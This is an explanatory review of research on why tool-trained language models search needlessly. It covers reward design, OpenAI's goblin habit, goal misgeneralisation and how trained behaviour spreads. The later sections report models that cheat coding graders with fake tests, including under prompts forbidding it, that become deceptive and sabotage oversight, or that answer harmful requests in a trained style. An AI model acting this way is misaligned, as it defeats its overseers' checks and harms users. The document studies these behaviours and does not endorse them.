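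Comparing a model with and without a tool has another weakness, because having a tool can change the model's answer even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models tools that could not help, such as a weather lookup for a question about what an anemometer is. The models called these tools in 2.4% to 76% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called them in only 7.8% of cases, yet its share of correct answers fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, often because it claimed that it could only do what the tool did. Some of the harm that Xie and colleagues attribute to searching could also come from just having a search tool.

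Benchmark questions are also a poor guide to how often people encounter needless searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared models on the same prompts and found that GPT searched on 14% of them and Claude on 83%. In real ChatGPT conversations, the share of prompts that led to a search rose over time and was higher for travel than for health. These figures don't show whether Claude searched too much or GPT too little, because we don't know which prompts needed a search.

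### Why the counts do not reveal the cause

The benchmarks give good evidence that models often search for answers they already have, but they don't give a single rate that holds across models and questions. They also can't establish why models search. Kale's counts can't distinguish whether GPT-5-mini searched on questions it could already answer because of doubt about its memory, a learned habit or reward-seeking.

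Comparing models with different training doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because the models usually differ in other ways too. Zeng and colleagues found that four models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools made an average of 1.42 calls per easy problem, compared with 0.86 for six general open models. That fits the idea that reward encourages needless calls, but the four models' averages ranged from 0.21 to 3.09, and the models differed in size and training recipe.

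Xie and colleagues mention outcome reward as a source of inefficiency, but they tested only finished models and never varied the reward. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would need to train copies of one model, changing only the reward, and then count each copy's searches on questions unlike those in the training set.

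## Does training on search tasks produce searching that ignores the question?

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on small open models, usually starting from Search-R1, a training recipe by Jin and colleagues. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) calls Search-R1 a representative baseline for research agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### The Search-R1 experiment

Jin and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used both base models, which are trained only to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow requests. The prompt allowed the model to search any number of times and to answer directly if it needed no outside knowledge.

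For each search, a retriever called E5 returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model could take at most four actions per question. The training questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), whose questions mostly ask for a single fact, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

Jin and colleagues rewarded exact-match answers and masked the retrieved passages, leaving them out of the update. The 7B base model averaged 43.1% across seven sets of questions with masking and 34.3% without it. A Qwen2.5 model that was automatically given passages scored 30.4%, and one trained by reinforcement learning without search scored 27.6%. These results were strong for small models in early 2025 but are now mainly of historical interest.

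In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the trained model was asked for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. It looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and got "McComb, Mississippi". It then searched for McComb's location, although it already had the city and the state. The researchers interpret the last search as the model verifying its conclusion, but a habit of searching once more would look the same.

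### Does the number of searches depend on the question?

In May 2026 a researcher published a blog post about retraining Search-R1 to find out whether the models adjust their searching to the question. Jin and colleagues had trained on a mix of NQ and HotpotQA, but the researcher trained separate models on each. The study also compared two model sizes, base and instruction-tuned models, and two algorithms, GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO compares a rollout with the prediction of a second trained network instead of the average of a group.

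The researcher tested the resulting sixteen models on three sets of single-fact questions, including PopQA, and three sets of questions that require several facts, including MuSiQue.

| Model | NQ-trained: single-fact | NQ-trained: several facts | HotpotQA-trained: single-fact | HotpotQA-trained: several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base, GRPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3B base, PPO | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
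| 3B instruct, GRPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.97 |
| 3B instruct, PPO | 1.46 | 2.04 | 2.24 | 2.78 |
| 7B base, GRPO | 1.39 | 2.05 | 1.36 | 1.98 |
| 7B base, PPO | 1.79 | 2.59 | 1.41 | 2.19 |
| 7B instruct, GRPO | 1.29 | 2.06 | 1.46 | 2.32 |
| 7B instruct, PPO | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.03 | 2.87 |

*Average searches per question, at the point in training where each model scored best.*

Comparing how often one trained model searches on the two kinds of question shows the effect of the question, because nothing else changes. Five of the sixteen models searched equally often on both. The 3B base models searched once per question, whether it came from PopQA or the much harder MuSiQue. The other eleven, including every 7B model, made 0.5 to 0.9 more searches when the question required several facts.

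Making the same number of searches for every question looks like a learned habit. One search is reasonable for a PopQA question that the model can't answer from memory, but probably too few for a MuSiQue question. The inflexible models may therefore have searched too little on hard questions as well as too much on easy ones. The study didn't check which answers the models already knew, and none of its test sets consisted of questions where a search would plainly be useless.

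Comparing the NQ-trained and HotpotQA-trained versions of a model isolates the effect of the training questions. Training on HotpotQA instead of NQ added an average of about 0.2 searches per question, with increases of 0.13 to 0.30 on the six test sets. The researcher concludes that harder training questions raise a model's overall search rate without teaching it which questions need more searches.

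Results for the individual models don't support such a uniform effect. All four instruction-tuned models searched more after training on HotpotQA, by about 0.5 searches on average, while the base models barely changed or searched less. The 3B instruct model trained with GRPO also adjusted its searching to the question after training on HotpotQA, but not after training on NQ. There was only one model for each combination, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

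*AutoSearch* independently reports similarly constant counts. Without the reward for efficient searching, a 3B base model made 3.2 to 3.4 searches per question on all six test sets, whether the questions were simple or complex. Three searches for a single fact are harder to justify than one. However, the model was still rewarded separately for the quality of its searches, which encouraged it to search more.

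Larger models may be better at adapting their tool use to the problem. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a code tool, first by imitation and then with outcome reward alone. On school-level problems, the 7B model went from 1.5 to 2.2 calls per problem, while the 32B model went from 1.0 to 0.5. The 32B model's calls rose from 1.4 to 3.2 and 4.1 on two sets of competition problems. It learned to use the tool less where it was least needed, even though the reward didn't penalise calls. The study tested only two sizes of one model family, and with a code tool instead of search, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models search as inflexibly as the 3B ones.

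### Using up the search budget

The models in the retraining study had three turns to search before they had to answer, and each turn could contain more than one search. Under PPO, most runs searched more as training went on, and two 7B models trained on NQ reached about four searches per question. GRPO runs levelled off at one or two. The reward and the questions were the same, so how much a model searches after training depends partly on the algorithm the developer uses to turn rewards into updates.

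The researcher also tested whether stating the budget in the prompt made a difference, using four 3B instruct models.

| Model | Searches: budget hidden | Searches: budget stated | Accuracy: budget hidden | Accuracy: budget stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GRPO | 1.40 | 1.55 | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| HotpotQA, PPO | 3.98 | 1.80 | 40.3% | 32.9% |
| NQ, GRPO | 1.14 | 1.58 | 33.4% | 35.0% |
| NQ, PPO | 3.67 | 2.24 | 35.6% | 35.9% |

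Stating the budget moved every model towards an average of about two searches per question. The researcher takes this as a sign that a model has a single setting for how often to search and does not judge whether each further search is worthwhile. The averages don't establish this, because a model that dropped only its useless searches would also average fewer. The accuracy figures are more informative. The NQ-trained PPO model made 1.4 fewer searches per question without losing accuracy, so those searches had contributed little. The HotpotQA-trained model's accuracy fell by seven percentage points, so at least some of its extra searches had been useful.

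Exact-match reward can also leave a model searching until it runs out of turns. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), 22.8% of rollouts from models trained with this reward hit the turn limit or ended without a readable answer. The figure was 12.7% with a reward that gave credit for partly correct answers, and 5.0% when the reward also covered formatting. Among completed rollouts, accuracy was highest after two searches. Models may search more when a question is harder, so this doesn't show that a third search did harm.

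### What if the search engine is broken?

One test in the retraining study replaced the search engine during training, either with a substitute that returned three random, unrelated documents for every query or with one that returned nothing.

When the search tool returned random documents, all three runs went from about 1.1 searches per question to zero within roughly 150 training steps. When it returned empty results, no run learned to stop searching, and several stayed near one search per question. A 3B base model trained on NQ with PPO went from about 1.1 searches per question to 3.2, and the instruction-tuned version reached 4.5 before its training broke down.

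Searching was useless in both cases, but only the random documents misled the model and lowered its reward. The advantage formula therefore predicts that training would discourage searching when it returns random documents and have no consistent effect when it returns nothing. It doesn't predict the increase in searching, which the researcher attributes to PPO's exploration. Another possibility is that each empty search gave the model another turn to reason, so searching and correct answers still occurred together. The study doesn't test either explanation.

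Continued searching with an empty search engine is consistent with habit, but a model that reasoned perfectly about its reward would also have had no incentive to stop, because the reward did not penalize searches. The test is therefore better evidence about the reward than about why the model searched. Rewarding only the outcome can leave completely useless searching in place, and sometimes lets it increase.

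### When training collapses

Most runs eventually collapsed. Accuracy and search counts typically peaked within the first 50 to 200 steps, and later the models produced rows of exclamation marks or stopped writing valid searches. A fall to zero searches late in a run is therefore not evidence that the model learned to do without them. In the random-document runs, the fall came early and quickly, so the researcher treats it as learning.

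The models' reasoning often became incoherent before their accuracy fell. When asked who Jared Kushner's father-in-law is, one model switched from English to a mix of languages and code fragments, then gave the correct name and was rewarded. In that training run, the researcher counted 88 correct responses containing more than 30 non-Latin characters. Outcome reward reinforces gibberish that precedes a correct answer, just as it reinforces a redundant search.

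In Jin and colleagues' runs, by contrast, PPO remained stable while GRPO collapsed. The retraining study is one researcher's blog post, and the instability seen there could depend on details of its set-up. The study also used small models and tested them only on factual questions.

### Searching for the principle of addition

Sha, Cui and Wang (2025), in *SEM*, give a more striking example of an unnecessary search. They asked a model "1+1=?". The model wrote that this was a straightforward mathematical question, then searched for "What is the basic principle of addition in mathematics?" The results were about a counting rule in combinatorics. The model wrote that they were not directly related, then solved the sum itself.

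Sha and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to search using *ReSearch* (2025), a method that uses GRPO and gives the model no example reasoning to imitate. The 14B model searched on 55% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 31% of the exam questions in MMLU. A version with search but without this training searched on 15% and 12%. By contrast, the 7B model almost never searched, even on MuSiQue.

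Sha and colleagues warn that their mixture of training data made ReSearch unstable, so models either relied too much on search or failed to use it. The "1+1" case could therefore come from a poorly trained model. Even the 14B model's searching depended somewhat on the question, since it searched on every MuSiQue question but only a third of MMLU questions.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested searching on mathematics problems in a more controlled way. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, with both a search tool and a Python tool available. In each run, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. They then gave the model new mathematics problems with and without the cue.

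| Cue added to factual questions in training | DeepMath: searched with cue | DeepMath: searched without | GSM8K: searched with cue | GSM8K: searched without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web index entry | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Label reading "reference" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The cue raised the search rate by as much as 39 percentage points. The mathematics problem stayed the same, so the extra searches must be a response to the cue. A model trained without any cue showed increases of less than two points, so the cue's wording alone does not explain the effect. This is much stronger evidence for a learned habit than a constant search count, because the trigger is known and is unrelated to whether a search would help.

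The model rarely searched on mathematics problems without a cue, so learning to search on factual questions did not make it search on mathematics in general. Its training set included mathematics problems, so it could learn to treat the two kinds of question differently, whereas Search-R1 trained only on factual questions and used the same prompt for all of them.

Labels suggesting computer code raised searches by at most 3.5 points when attached to the same factual questions, so the cue apparently had to suggest searching already. The searching habit survived when Yang and colleagues weakened the link between the answer-tag instruction and factual questions to 80%, but it had largely vanished at 70%. Each result comes from a single run of 30 training steps, so the exact threshold may not hold elsewhere.

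Yang and colleagues also tried keeping the cues but deducting reward for every call that another language model judged unnecessary. Searches on mathematics then fell to 0.3% or less. The cues therefore had their effect only when the reward did not penalise unnecessary calls.

### Rewarding the call itself

Some developers reward tool calls directly, often to get a model to start using a tool. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes one such recipe, R1-Searcher, whose first phase rewards only correct formatting and the use of search.

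Rewarding a model for making tool calls can lead it to make far too many. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a 7B model learned to use chemistry tools from a reward that counted how many of the required calls it made, with no penalty for extra ones. It made 18.3 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of cases it ran out of calls before answering. Adding a precision term, which lowers the reward for unnecessary calls, brought the number of calls back to about what was needed.

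*LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a bonus for up to 30 calls, but only when the answer earns reward, because an unconditional bonus could encourage redundant searching. This safeguard does little to discourage searching on questions the model can already answer, since a needless call followed by a right answer still earns the bonus.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found this problem with a tool for enlarging parts of an image. Correct answers earned an extra 0.1 reward if they used the tool. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images, then called it more often, both on questions it failed without the tool and on those it could already solve. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding calls increases needless ones. The newer Qwen3-VL, which was already familiar with such tools, changed little.

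A habit of using a tool, learned in earlier training, can nearly disappear when later training gives no bonus for it. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started with a model that had already learned to zoom into images and trained it on spatial reasoning with outcome reward. The share of rollouts using the tool fell from around 20% early in training to about 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. Bonuses for using the tool kept its use high but improved accuracy only marginally.

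In other cases the behaviour continues after the reward is removed. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first rewarded a model for using image tools, then removed that reward and trained it only for accuracy. The model still made three to five tool calls per sample, compared with about one for a model that had skipped the first stage. Some of those calls may have been useful rather than habitual.

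*PRIOR* (2026) offers a possible reason for the difference. Its researchers taught copies of a model low, medium or high tool use by imitation, then gave them all the same outcome reward. Tool use that was poorly matched to success tended to fade, though not completely. Among rollouts that used tools, the medium copy fell from 2.4 calls to 1.6, still above the low copy, which stayed near 1.1. These results concern how long a habit lasts as training continues, not whether it spreads to other kinds of task.

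## Why would a reward given in one context change behaviour in another?

A reward can change behaviour in contexts outside training because the same network produces the model's replies in every context. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely on the training questions, and many of those parameters also help produce replies to every other question.

### An illustration with two contexts

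The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users ask a model about obscure facts in context A and give it simple sums in context B. Before training, the model searches the web with a probability of 0.12 in both contexts.

The effect of training is easier to follow in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.50 and about −2 when p is 0.12. We can model the log-odds of searching in each context as the sum of a term shared by both contexts and a term specific to that context.

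Developers now reward searching only in A. Raising either the shared term or A's own term makes searching in A more likely, so training raises both, here by 2 each. A's score rises to +2, which gives a search probability of 0.88. The shared term also raises B's score to 0, a probability of 0.50, although nobody rewarded a search there.

| Stage | Shared term | A's own term | B's own term | Probability of searching in A | Probability of searching in B |
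|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| After rewarding searches in A | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| After making searches costly in B | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

*An invented example.*

Training the model on sums as well might not undo the change. If it gets the sums right with or without a search, an outcome reward gives every rollout the same score, and B stays at 0.50. B falls back only if searching lowers the reward on sums, for instance because each search is penalised or because search results lead to wrong answers.

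In the last row of the table, such training lowers the shared term and B's own term by 1 each. Searching also becomes less likely in A, because A depends on the shared term. If developers kept alternating between the two contexts, the probability of searching would settle at 0.88 in A and 0.12 in B, and the contexts' own terms would account for the difference.

A real network has billions of parameters, and researchers can't tell by looking at them which are shared between contexts. To find out how far a change will spread, they have to train a model in one context and measure what it does in others.

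### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of transfer in a deployed model is ChatGPT's growing tendency to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, which OpenAI traces in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

The habit first became clear after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the same release in which calculator hacking appeared. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and it didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

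Mentions of creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that most of them came from conversations in which the user had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. This setting added a system prompt, which is text given to the model before the conversation, with instructions to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

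Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The prompt asks for playful language, which could explain some of that difference without any special training. But it can't explain the other third of the mentions, which came from responses without the prompt.

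OpenAI then looked for a reward that might be responsible by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

That figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. If creatures had no effect on the reward, outputs that mention them would still score higher in about half of the datasets by chance. Even a small difference in reward can matter, though, because an algorithm such as GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt. If the rollouts are otherwise equally good, the one with the goblin gets the higher advantage.

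OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, it tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

In terms of the two-context example, this suggests that almost all of the change came from the shared term. When an event is rare, adding a fixed amount to its log-odds multiplies its probability by a nearly fixed factor. An increase in the shared term would therefore multiply goblin mentions by about the same factor with and without the Nerdy prompt, while an increase in Nerdy's own term would make them grow faster with the prompt. Nerdy responses could still contain far more goblins because they started from a higher level.

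This is good evidence of transfer, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. OpenAI didn't publish a run with the Nerdy reward switched off, so something else in training could have raised mentions in both conditions. Given the audit, the Nerdy reward is still the most likely cause.

### How the habit reached the next model

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can carry such a habit from one stage of training to another. Developers reward a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often in its rollouts. Developers reuse some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins in later rollouts.

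Supervised fine-tuning makes every word of an example more likely, including words that didn't contribute to the reward. It can also spread a habit beyond its original context. If developers reuse a Nerdy response that mentions goblins but leave out the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary replies. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

A model trained only to imitate examples should mention goblins about as often as the examples do. For the habit to grow, the reward must keep reinforcing it, or the examples must mention goblins more often than the model normally does. Suppose 1% of a model's ordinary replies and 10% of its playful ones mention a goblin. If developers trained the next model on equal numbers of each, 5.5% of its examples would mention one.

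A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The data therefore contained the kind of examples the loop requires. We don't know how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from them, because nobody has published a comparison with a model trained without them.

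OpenAI began its fixes by retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. If former Nerdy users began to get ordinary replies, the shares given above imply a fall of about two-thirds. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

These changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when used without the Nerdy prompt. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the prompt that developers had rewarded it under.

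Employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning creatures when they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt there. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction discourages the model from expressing the habit but doesn't change its parameters. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

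### The coin at the end of the level

An earlier experiment shows that a reward may not determine which behaviour a system learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to earn any.

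In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

An agent can pick up a coin by accident, so the test needs a baseline. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%.

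Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall that had always been next to the coin. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent kept moving right. "Go right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In an independent replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

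This remedy works in CoinRun because an agent that runs past the coin loses the reward. Adding easy questions to search training would not have the same effect if the reward depended only on the final answer, because a model that searched and then answered correctly would still get the full reward.

Another of the team's games is closer to unnecessary searching. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to pursue keys, a means to the reward, even when it needed no more of them. Similarly, a model that learned to search on hard questions might also search on easy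 ones.

### When narrow training spreads widely

Rewarding a model's behaviour in one subject can also cause much broader changes in its behaviour in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance, law or health. They then asked unrelated questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. As training went on, the models gave more malicious answers and more answers that promoted illegal or unethical acts. The effect was stronger in models without safety training.

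In related experiments with GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in models trained on bad advice. The pattern behaves much like a shared term, because one change to it affects answers on many subjects.

How far the behaviour spread depended on what the model had learned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly malicious.

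Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same computing power and 95% of the same data. For the remaining 5%, one model received more ordinary data, and the other received conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, it scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking, compared with 0.136 for the other model.

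Because the two models differed so little, this is stronger causal evidence than the goblin investigation. But honesty and caution are useful in almost any conversation, so it's obvious how a reward for them in one field would apply in others. It's less obvious how a reward for searching would apply when the user asks for a sum.

Rewarded behaviour can carry over even to contexts where instructions forbid it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a small Qwen3 model on programming problems, using a single system prompt and a grader that the model could fool by supplying its own fake test. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its responses under that prompt, 41.8% under the default prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating.

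Rewarded behaviour spreads less to some contexts than to others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on a small coding task also cheated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but did so less often on harder problems from LeetCode. *Countdown-Code* attributes the lower rate to the difficulty of cheating on harder problems. A low rate in a new context can therefore mean that the model has less opportunity to repeat the behaviour there.

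### When training stays in its context

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much more limited transfer. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. On one set of similar tasks, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on another set of coding tasks and on single-turn tasks that state how the answer will be scored. The model already cheated often on the single-turn tasks, which left less room for an increase.

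The other experiment by Khursheed and colleagues shows how a penalty can help confine a behaviour to the context where it was rewarded. They rewarded the model for answering requests that it should refuse when the requests were written in a particular style, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. The rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% on new requests in that style, rose somewhat in a related style and barely changed for plain requests. The penalty for answering plain requests has the same role as the penalty for searching in context B.

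Zhao and colleagues studied what determines how far a behaviour spreads. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach two small models four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 trained models. The team then tested every model under other prompts too.

They hypothesise that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that keeps the model close to this default should change the default, so the trained behaviour should spread widely to other prompts. To measure closeness, they compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default prompt, both before training. The further a training prompt was from the default, the more the trained behaviour was limited to that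 prompt. The average correlation for this relationship was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

Behaviour learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the default prompt, spread to most other prompts. Behaviour spread much less when Zhao and colleagues penalised any change in the model's responses under the default prompt.

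| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

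*Share of responses showing the behaviour after supervised fine-tuning under "You are a helpful assistant".*

The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but it reduced the behaviour under many other prompts. This supports the idea of a shared default. It also shows that a model can learn a behaviour in one context without repeating it in all others.

One of the other prompts, "Playful Mentor", resembles ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. After training to mention goblins under this prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was about 62 percentage points higher under it than under other prompts, so the habit mostly stayed in the context where the model had learned it. The habit spread more readily in ChatGPT. The results aren't directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues taught small models by imitation and measured a gap in percentage points, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning and compared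 proportional increases.

Earlier training can also determine which behaviours spread together. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained a model on documents about a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. They then fine-tuned it only to explain science in the duck's style, and it began to discourage friendships too. Across three such characters, the behaviour left out of fine-tuning appeared in 49% to 93% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses to relevant questions. The figure was at most 10% when they instead fine-tuned the model on a behaviour that was similar to the character's but not linked to the other behaviour in the documents, such as explaining science in a teacher's style.

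The experiment used supervised training and didn't involve tools. But it suggests that similarity between two contexts is, alone, a poor predictor of whether behaviour will transfer between them, because documents from an earlier stage of training can connect behaviours that seem unrelated.

Behaviour can spread to other contexts even when training is meant to confine it to one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to tie unsafe behaviour to a made-up marker in the prompt. The model also behaved unsafely without the marker when a prompt merely told it that it was in "quarantine mode".

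### From a word to a web search

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that is only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. A needless search fits a similar description, but it differs from a verbal tic in several ways, which limits what we can learn about it from the goblin example.

A web search takes time, costs money and uses up some of the space available for a rollout, so a limit on length can discourage searching. Such a limit puts hardly any pressure on mentions of goblins, which add only a word or two to a reply.

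A search also returns text that can change the answer. When the search engine in the Search-R1 retraining study returned random documents, the models stopped searching, because the documents misled them and lowered their reward. A verbal tic, such as mentioning goblins where they don't belong, doesn't give the model false information, so a search habit should be easier to unlearn than a tic wherever searching makes answers worse.

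This difference largely disappears on easy questions, because an outcome reward is the same with or without the search. A needless search is then like a mention of goblins, which can also survive training without affecting whether the answer is correct.

The feedback loop could also reinforce needless searches. Developers often keep only rollouts with correct answers when they choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. That filter would keep a rollout with a needless search before a correct answer, and the next model would learn to imitate both the search and the answer. Needless searches would also be harder to remove from the data than mentions of goblins. A text filter can find the word "goblin", but identifying a needless search requires knowing what the model would have answered without it.

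More direct evidence comes from *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (2025), in which Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model to use Python, with rewards on mathematics problems only. They then tested it on physics, biology, business and philosophy. The number of turns in which it used the tool followed the same trend in these subjects as in mathematics. A tendency to call a tool can thus transfer to subjects where the model was never rewarded for it, even though calls take extra time.

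Here the transfer was useful overall. Chen and colleagues' final 7B model averaged 53.2% on three general reasoning benchmarks, compared with 44.7% for the original model without the tool. They also rewarded correctly formatted tool calls, which may have encouraged the model to make more calls. They did not count unnecessary calls, so the extra turns in philosophy could reflect useful calculations, a learned habit or both.

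The closest case involving unnecessary tool calls is the 14B model that Sha and colleagues trained with ReSearch. It searched far more often on school mathematics than a version without that training, but the training was unstable, and the smaller model did not show the same increase.

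## Is the model following a habit, seeking reward or misjudging the question?

Suppose a user asks a chat model who wrote *Hamlet*, and the model searches the web although it would have answered correctly from memory. There are at least four possible explanations. The question may trigger a learned habit of searching. The model may be seeking reward by trying to score well with a grader. It may misjudge its memory as less reliable than it is and search to be safe. Or it may be obeying an instruction in the prompt, such as a developer's request for sources.

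All four leave the same query in the log. They differ in what should happen when a researcher changes the model's situation.

| Explanation | The prompt supplies the answer | The researcher removes the instruction to search | The model comes to believe that its grader penalises searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | Keeps searching while the trigger is there | Keeps searching, unless the instruction was the trigger | Keeps searching |
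| Reward-seeking | Keeps searching if it still expects reward for it | Keeps searching, unless the instruction was its clue to what the grader wants | Stops |
| Misjudgement | Stops | Keeps searching | Mostly keeps searching, because it still wants to be right |
| Obedience | Keeps searching if the instruction covers every question | Stops | Keeps searching |

Each of these tests is easy to spoil. A researcher could supply the answer by adding a line to the prompt that says William Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and that an editor has checked this. The line shouldn't ask the model to skip the search, because the model might then stop searching only because it was told to. Adding the line also makes the prompt less like the training questions, which could weaken a habit slightly.

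Removing an instruction can also be a misleading test of whether a model searches out of obedience. Yang and colleagues' model searched less on mathematics problems without the instruction to put its answer between tags, but that instruction had only triggered a habit. A better test is to replace the instruction with one that forbids searching and see whether the model complies.

The causes can also combine. Suppose a model searches on 40% of the questions it can answer from memory, and the rate falls to 15% when the prompt supplies the answers. Doubt about its memory would then probably explain most of the needless searches, but the searches that remain would need another explanation.

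Changing what a model believes about its grader is the hardest of the three tests to carry out, but it is the only one that directly tests for reward-seeking. Whether it is worth doing depends partly on how likely reinforcement learning is to produce a reward-seeking model.

### Does rewarding a model make it want reward?

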